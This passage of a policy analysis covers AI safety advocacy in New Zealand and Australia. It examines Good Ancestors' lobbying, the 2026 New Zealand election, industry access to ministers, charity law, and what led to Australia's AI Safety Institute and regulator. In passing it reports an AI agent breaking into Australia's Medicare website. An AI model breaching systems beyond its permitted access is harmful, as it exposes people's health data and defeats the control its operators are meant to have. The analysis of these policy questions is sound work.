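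These views are compatible, since a tribe can want AI and also want to control how others use its data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori charity, has pursued both aims by building its own speech recognition model, which transcribes te reo Māori with 92% accuracy. The model is also evidence against a strict reading of the government's first premise, because local people built something they could not simply have bought.

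Collective rights are harder to enforce than individual ones. Tribes, families and individuals may disagree about who can give consent, and a New Zealand rule would have little effect on an American company that has already copied the data from the internet. The government has more leverage when it buys AI, because it can write conditions into the contract.

### A small and mostly academic community

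There is no reliable count of the people who work on AI safety in New Zealand. More than 20 experts initially signed the open letter, according to RNZ's *Experts send open letter to govt calling for better AI regulation* (2025). It later passed 800 signatures, according to The Spinoff's *Flight of the Conchords and AI*, but the signatories include members of the public, staff of AI startups and the leaders of the Green Party. The total is therefore a better measure of support for regulation than of how many people work in the field. The Christchurch conference drew about 80 people, but most of them presumably have other jobs.

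Most of the prominent critics are academics who comment on AI policy alongside teaching and research. They focus mainly on present harms such as deepfakes, fraud and biased decisions. Lensen and McGavin also run an AI consultancy, which Lensen disclosed as a possible conflict of interest. New rules could bring them clients, though that is true of anyone who advises businesses on AI.

Catastrophic risk became a prominent subject only in September 2026, after a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic warned that AI could wipe out humanity. In *Should we put the brakes on AI?*, Tribe (2026) asked experts about AI company heads' call to slow development. Barraclough took the danger seriously but wanted to keep attention on the people who choose a model, its safeguards and its supervision before they "hit the enter key". He also worried that he could not name an MP who could keep up with the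 technology.

Industry is better organised. The AI Forum has more than 230 member organisations, and its annual summit attracts hundreds of people. Businesses welcomed the strategy, while critics called it a "dangerous path forward", according to RNZ's *Government unveils its first-ever national artificial intelligence strategy* (2025).

### Why there is no New Zealand Good Ancestors

Australia and New Zealand have similar technology-neutral laws, and their publics are similarly wary of AI. But New Zealand has no policy charity with the reach of Australia's Good Ancestors, and its smaller population may be enough to explain this. Good Ancestors lists four staff, and Australia has about 28 million people. At the same rate per person, New Zealand would have less than one full-time advocate.

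Visible philanthropic support is also more modest in New Zealand than in Australia, where Good Ancestors has had substantial American grants and the Minderoo Foundation pays for a national campaign. In March 2026 Lensen won an award, sponsored by the Gama Foundation, for academics who act as society's "critic and conscience", according to Universities New Zealand's *Debating the future of AI and entrepreneurship wins academics Critic and Conscience* (2026). An award like this does not fund a policy team that can respond to every consultation.

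Australia also attracts New Zealanders who might otherwise start an organisation at home. They can live and work there without applying for a visa in advance, and the region's main community organisation already covers both countries. A funder who wants to influence policy in the region may reasonably prefer the larger country, which has an institute to improve and a bill to shape. Luck probably plays a part too, because Good Ancestors' AI work owes much to one former official with an unusual interest in catastrophic risk.

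New Zealand's lack of a charity like Good Ancestors does not by itself explain why its policy has diverged from Australia's. In December 2025, after more than two years of campaigning by Good Ancestors and its allies, Australia's approach to regulation was still close to New Zealand's. Australia's policy changed most after an AI agent broke into one of its government websites. New Zealand has had no comparable public shock, and Lensen fears that its politicians will not act until it has an "egregious" case.

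### The 2026 election

AI policy divided the main parties before the election of 7 November 2026. Labour's plan, which News Wire calls *AI in New Zealand's Interests*, has nearly the same title as Albanese's July speech and proposes a similar Office of AI. In *Election 2026* (2026), the New Zealand Labour Party argues that National's approach leaves too many decisions to large technology companies, and that National is pushing AI across the public service while cutting jobs there. Labour's spokesperson could not say what the plan would cost.

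| Party | Seats won | Who should oversee AI | Other proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | 40 | Existing departments, with no AI office or safety agency | Data centres must bring new power supply |
| Labour | 36 | An Office of AI and an online safety regulator | A person stays accountable for government decisions on access to services |
| Greens | 17 | An AI office that becomes an independent commission | A right to challenge AI-assisted decisions and opt out of them |
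| ACT | 13 | Somebody in government who monitors developments overseas | A law against deepfake abuse |

*Policies as News Wire reported them; seats from the final count.*

None of these proposals would require developers to have frontier models tested before release. Even if Labour and the Greens had won, New Zealand would have moved first towards the measures that Australian campaigners on AI's present harms wanted.

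The left did not win the 2026 election. MacManus (2026), in *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*, calculates that it cannot form a government even with the seven seats of the centrist Opportunity Party. Luxon also needs those seats and, according to Oliver, has dropped his campaign promise not to work with Opportunity. Until the parties reach an agreement, the light-touch policy continues.

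An Office of AI now looks unlikely unless National gives way in the negotiations. ACT leader David Seymour's idea of having an official watch developments overseas would be easier to agree on, because it suits National's wish to be a fast follower. It would also give New Zealand someone whose job is to notice an acute risk. Since 2024, the policy has assumed that ministers could do this.

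## Policy access and policy influence

New Zealand has no policy charity like Good Ancestors, so the best evidence on whether such a group makes a difference comes from Australia. A group has policy access when ministers, officials or committees hear it, and policy influence when what it says changes a decision. Changing an outcome is harder still, because a new rule reduces harm only if people obey it and it works.

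Good Ancestors' campaign on synthetic DNA shows how much policy access can differ from policy influence. DISR, the industry department, has released emails between the charity and the office of Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology. On 20 November 2025 the charity met one of his advisers, then sent a paper on making overseas suppliers check DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Its email included wording that the government could put in the National AI Plan. Within about an hour, the adviser had raised the idea with the department.

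The Plan came out twelve days later and mentioned a group of agencies working on AI and synthetic biology. Good Ancestors welcomed this, although the charity's own email shows that the group already existed. In May 2026 it was still asking for the screening rule, in a letter to the agriculture minister with more than 125 signatures. Good Ancestors had excellent access, but by then it had influenced at most one sentence in the Plan, and DNA suppliers faced no new requirements.

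### Policy windows

Good Ancestors chooses its projects partly by looking for a "policy window", which it defines as conditions that make change possible. The term comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how health and transport issues reached the US government's agenda. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three streams that flow largely independently:

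- Problems: conditions that officials have come to believe they should fix, often after a crisis.
- Policies: proposals that specialists develop, sometimes years before any minister wants them.
- Politics: elections, changes of minister, the public mood and pressure from organised groups.

A window opens when a new problem or a political change lets someone join all three. It can close quickly, so a group that starts writing its proposal after a crisis may be too late. On 20 November Good Ancestors also sent Charlton's office a plan for an AI safety institute that it had drafted with the Gradient Institute about a year earlier.

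The theory of policy windows is useful for planning advocacy, but it is a weak test of whether a group influenced policy. Anyone can identify a window after a law has passed, or explain a failure by saying the window was closed. A group that claims to be good at timing should name its windows in advance.

### How a small group gets heard in Canberra

Good Ancestors divides its work into an "inside game" of direct contact with advisers and decision-makers and an "outside game" of media work and alliances. Its submissions and testimony are on the public record, but much of the inside game is informal. The released emails mention coffee at Parliament House, a video call and short papers sent before meetings. In November 2025 Charlton attended a demonstration of AI misuse that the charity organised at Parliament House with CivAI, an American group. Good Ancestors has also joined the Attorney-General's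 reference group on copyright and AI.

Greg Sadler's 15 years in the public service probably help. The DNA proposal relied on a power that the Director of Biosecurity already has, so it needed no bill and almost no money. Officials can act on such a request much more easily than on a general call for safety.

As part of its outside game, Good Ancestors has recruited church groups, unions, animal advocates and youth groups. The DNA letter's signatories included PauseAI volunteers, the chair of Electronic Frontiers Australia, an Anthropic employee and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about existential risk. Ord had also supported the 2025 election letter, according to *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*. Good Ancestors reports that officials sometimes mention hearing "similar" ideas elsewhere. It attributes this to its outside game, though other people may have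 reached the same conclusions independently.

Crossbenchers can put a small group's concerns on the public record. At a Senate hearing in 2026, David Pocock made Tim Ayres, the industry minister, defend the Institute's budget in comparison with the British and Canadian figures, as Dudley-Nicholson reported. Kate Chaney consulted advocacy groups, academics and AI developers before publishing *The case for an Australian AI Safety Institute* (2025). She also signed the DNA letter and introduced a bill to criminalise downloading AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse material.

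Neither crossbencher has much power over votes, because Labor has a majority in the House and can pass bills in the Senate with only the Greens' support. Crossbenchers are better at getting explanations from ministers than at making them change policy.

Good Ancestors reported that its meetings with elected officials increased about tenfold over twelve months and included more senior ministers. It gave no totals, so the number could have risen from two to 20 or from ten to 100. Ministers were also paying more attention to AI generally, which would have led to more meetings for any competent group.

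The charity has said it has evidence that its approach works but "can't share it all in public". This is reasonable, because advisers would stop confiding in a group that published their conversations, but it leaves donors relying on the charity's word. The achievements it lists publicly are mostly forms of access, such as briefings and citations. Its clearest claim of influence is that it persuaded the government to change a fund's rules so that grants could go towards reducing catastrophic risks.

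### What access costs

Ministers also gain from these relationships. At 8.27 am on 24 November 2025, the day before the government announced the Institute, Charlton's adviser asked Good Ancestors for a chat. By 11.15 am the charity had supplied a quote that described a world-leading institute as "one of the best ways to keep Australians safe". According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, officials had given the minister's office a list of interested groups a few days earlier.

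The guardrails were dropped a week later. In February 2026 the charity told the adviser that it had enjoyed being able to "report good news" in the media. A group that praises ministers when they need it may get more meetings, but may also find it harder to criticise them. The charity nevertheless kept pressing the government, as the DNA letter shows.

Copyright was a harder test of Good Ancestors' independence. In March 2026, before a visit by Anthropic's leaders, the group prepared a brief for politicians and journalists that favoured a deal on using copyright works to train AI. It admitted to Charlton's office that this was "a slightly uncomfortable landing" for a group that usually wants more regulation. In May it proposed a permit for companies that train models in Australia. In return for legal certainty, companies would pay a fee, meet the government's expectations for data centres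 and let creators opt out. A separate public fund would support creators.

Charlton's office discussed the paper with the charity and introduced it to the Attorney-General's office. In July the Prime Minister promised artists control over the use and price of their work, which is hard to reconcile with a permit that allows training unless artists object. Although the charity had access to two ministers' offices, it apparently had little influence on this issue.

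### Access for AI companies

AI companies have met with more senior people. The table gives the most senior ministers listed for each organisation in the files DISR has released.

| Organisation | Ministers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ancestors | Charlton | July 2025 |
| OpenAI | Ayres | June 2025 |
| Tech Council of Australia | Ayres and Charlton | June 2025 |
| Google | Ayres, Charlton, the Treasurer and the finance minister | November 2025 |
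| Anthropic | The Prime Minister, Ayres and Charlton | April 2026 |
| Microsoft | The Prime Minister, Ayres and Charlton | April 2026 |

*Some entries come from diaries and briefs, which record planned meetings.*

The table cannot show how many meetings each side had. The diary extracts that DISR (2026) released cover only Ayres's dealings with technology industry heads, according to its disclosure log, so they would leave out most meetings with charities.

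OpenAI used a consultancy, Bourke Street Advisory, to arrange meetings. Its policy staff included Kate Pounder, the founding chief executive of the Tech Council, according to DISR files (2026). Before Ayres met the company's chief economist in June 2025, officials suggested that he ask for OpenAI's views on a plan for AI in government that ministers had not yet announced.

OpenAI also sought influence indirectly by paying for a report on AI's economic value, which a coalition of industry associations oversaw and planned to release in October 2025. A minister who heard the same figures from several associations might have taken them for independent opinions, although OpenAI disclosed the funding in its invitation to Ayres.

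On 1 December 2025 the minister's office sent OpenAI and Anthropic copies of the National AI Plan, a day before its release. This was privileged access, but it is weak evidence that the companies shaped the Plan, which ministers had finished by then. Anthropic also negotiated the text of its memorandum with the government, and officials accepted its changes with "only two minor exceptions", according to DISR (2026). Some negotiation over wording is normal, because a memorandum needs both parties' consent.

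Good Ancestors can offer the government expertise and public support, but AI companies' main advantage is that they can offer investment, such as data centres. The department's brief for the Prime Minister's meeting with Anthropic listed encouraging the company's investment first among the government's aims.

### Money and charity law

Most of the charity's known funding comes from overseas. The two Open Philanthropy grants total US$291,000 a year. Longterm Wiki's *Good Ancestors Policy* dates them to December 2024 and lists another US$171,000 from the same funder that year. ACX Grants gave Sadler US$65,000, according to Scene Wiki's *Greg Sadler*. Britain's AI Security Institute has also paid for some of the charity's research on new AI risks.

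Good Ancestors does not want more than half its money to come from one donor. To accept US$291,000 a year from Open Philanthropy, it must therefore raise at least as much elsewhere, and the ACX grant would cover less than a quarter of that. The rule limits any one funder's power over the charity, but most of the other donors interested in AI safety are also American or British. If they all lost interest in Australia at the same time, the rule would do little to protect the charity.

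The charity blames its difficulty in raising money at home partly on Australian charity law. The Charities Act 2013 does allow a charity to promote a change in law or policy that furthers its charitable purpose, and to compare or rank parties' policies, but the charity may not have the purpose of promoting or opposing a party or candidate. The campaign's 2025 scorecard could therefore rate the parties' AI policies.

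Australian donors can deduct a gift only if the recipient is a "deductible gift recipient", a status that many registered charities lack. The eligible categories do not include reducing catastrophic risk as such, so a group doing this work must qualify under another category, such as research. For someone on the top tax rate of 47%, including the Medicare levy, a deductible gift of A$1,000 costs A$530 after tax. Good Ancestors counts among its successes a government review's recommendation to extend deductions to catastrophic risk reduction, but donors will benefit only if parliament changes the law.

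### Distance and small size

Fundraising from Australia is slower because most large donors know British and American politics better than Australian politics. With a team of only four, the weeks Sadler spends on grant applications leave less time for meeting ministers. The team has also had to cover copyright, biosecurity, consumer law and the Institute, while a large company could assign a different person to each.

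A small capital also has advantages. The charity's Canberra-based staff can visit Parliament House at short notice, and one helpful adviser can introduce them to another minister's office. A grantmaker on Manifund guessed that it would take fewer people to influence policy in Australia than in Britain or the United States, and added that other countries might copy a successful policy, as more than 20 did with Australia's plain tobacco packaging.

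Tobacco regulation is an encouraging precedent for rules on what people import or buy, such as synthetic DNA, but less so for rules on training models, which mostly happens overseas. The charity noted in its letter that the United States, the European Union, Britain and New Zealand were already moving towards DNA screening. Australia could help make screening a global norm, but it would not be the only country setting an example.

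### Did advocates cause the Institute?

Advocates began asking for an institute in 2024 and got one in November 2025. Its budget averages about A$7.5 million a year, slightly less than the lowest sum Good Ancestors had requested. In a paper that month, Chaney called for an institute that was independent and well resourced. The government instead placed it inside a department and gave it a modest budget.

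Officials reported on 24 November that planning for the Institute's structure, recruitment and computer systems was already well advanced, so neither her paper nor the charity's November emails can explain the decision. If advocates influenced the government, they did so earlier, perhaps through the 2024 Senate inquiry, the January 2025 budget submission or the July meeting.

Other explanations fit the same dates. Officials had worked with foreign institutes since 2024 and may have wanted their own. Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea already had one, so Australia might have followed without a campaign. Ministers were also about to shelve the guardrails and needed something else to announce. The department's brief called the Institute "a key element of Australia's regulatory approach".

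The first official proposal for an institute would help distinguish between these explanations. The charity's claim would be weaker if officials wrote the proposal before the campaign began, and stronger if they borrowed details from the plan that Good Ancestors drafted with Gradient. That plan identified AI agents as a gap in other institutes' work, and the Australian Institute's first publication was Gradient's report on groups of agents. This may reflect the plan's influence, but the department had already commissioned Gradient to write about agents in 2025. Cabinet papers normally stay closed for 20 years, so the best evidence may not appear until 2046.

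Advocates probably made the Institute easier to approve by giving ministers a worked-out plan and a group of supporters. There is little evidence so far that they increased its budget.

### Why did the guardrails fail?

Good Ancestors had access while ministers were deciding what to do about the guardrails. Charlton's office put the charity in touch with the department about its Stress Test, and the charity found the conversation helpful. But the government still shelved the guardrails and did not propose the AI Act that the charity wanted. Several explanations are plausible, and dated drafts of the National AI Plan could help to test them:

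- Industry persuaded ministers. Drafts that dropped particular duties soon after companies objected to them would support this.
- The Productivity Commission persuaded ministers. If drafts from before August 2025 already omitted the guardrails, the Commission gave ministers cover for a decision they had made without it.
- The new minister had different views. Ayres replaced Ed Husic in May 2025, as Startup Daily reported. Advice showing that the guardrails had already stalled under Husic would count against this.
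- The government feared a dispute with the United States. Trade or diplomatic advice linking the guardrails to tariffs would support this.

In June 2024, officials sent Husic a process for selecting members of a planned expert advisory group, according to DISR (2024). Dudley-Nicholson reported that the government expected the group to develop the guardrails. Denham Sadler's *Govt spent $200k on AI group before axing it* (2026) reported that the government later abandoned the group. If ministers lost interest in it before the May 2025 election, neither Ayres nor the Commission's August report could have started the retreat.

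Advocates may also have made the retreat easier. After Charlton challenged the charity at their July 2025 meeting, it replied by email that, "setting aside regulation", Australia should speed up technical safety work, which an institute would help. The email also described an AI Act. A minister could accept the first suggestion and ignore the second, which is roughly what the government did, although the emails contain no evidence that Charlton reasoned this way.

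### Did the breach create the regulator?

The third case fits Kingdon's theory best. In May 2026 Charlton said the government had not created a single AI regulator because AI would be in "every single part of our economy", according to MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026). In September OpenAI disclosed the Medicare breach, and The Nightly's *‘Science fiction’: Experts warn AI regulation ‘urgent’* (2026) reported calls for action. The next day The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health* (2026) reported that the planned laws might include mandatory breach reporting. The government promised a regulator on 10 November, according to The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026).

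The timing is strong evidence that the breach mattered, but it was not the only cause. Anthony Albanese had promised mandatory standards in July, before his office knew about the breach, and Middleton attributes that decision to tensions within Labor and competition for investment. A law was already coming, and the breach probably shifted its focus towards safety. Departmental papers from July and August would test this. If they include an option for a safety regulator, officials were considering one before the breach became public.

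The case that advocates influenced the law's contents is stronger than the case that they influenced its timing. Good Ancestors had proposed published safety frameworks and incident reporting, and Electronic Frontiers Australia had asked for an AI safety law and a dedicated regulator. But a law California passed in 2025 also required the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, so Australian officials could have copied those requirements from it.

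The 2027 bill may provide better evidence of Good Ancestors' influence. The charity told Charlton's office in July 2025 that an AI Act should let a minister or regulator make international safety standards binding as they develop, much as Australia does in aviation. If the bill includes that mechanism and officials' working papers cite the charity, the charity's claim to influence will be much stronger than if the bill only requires companies to report incidents.
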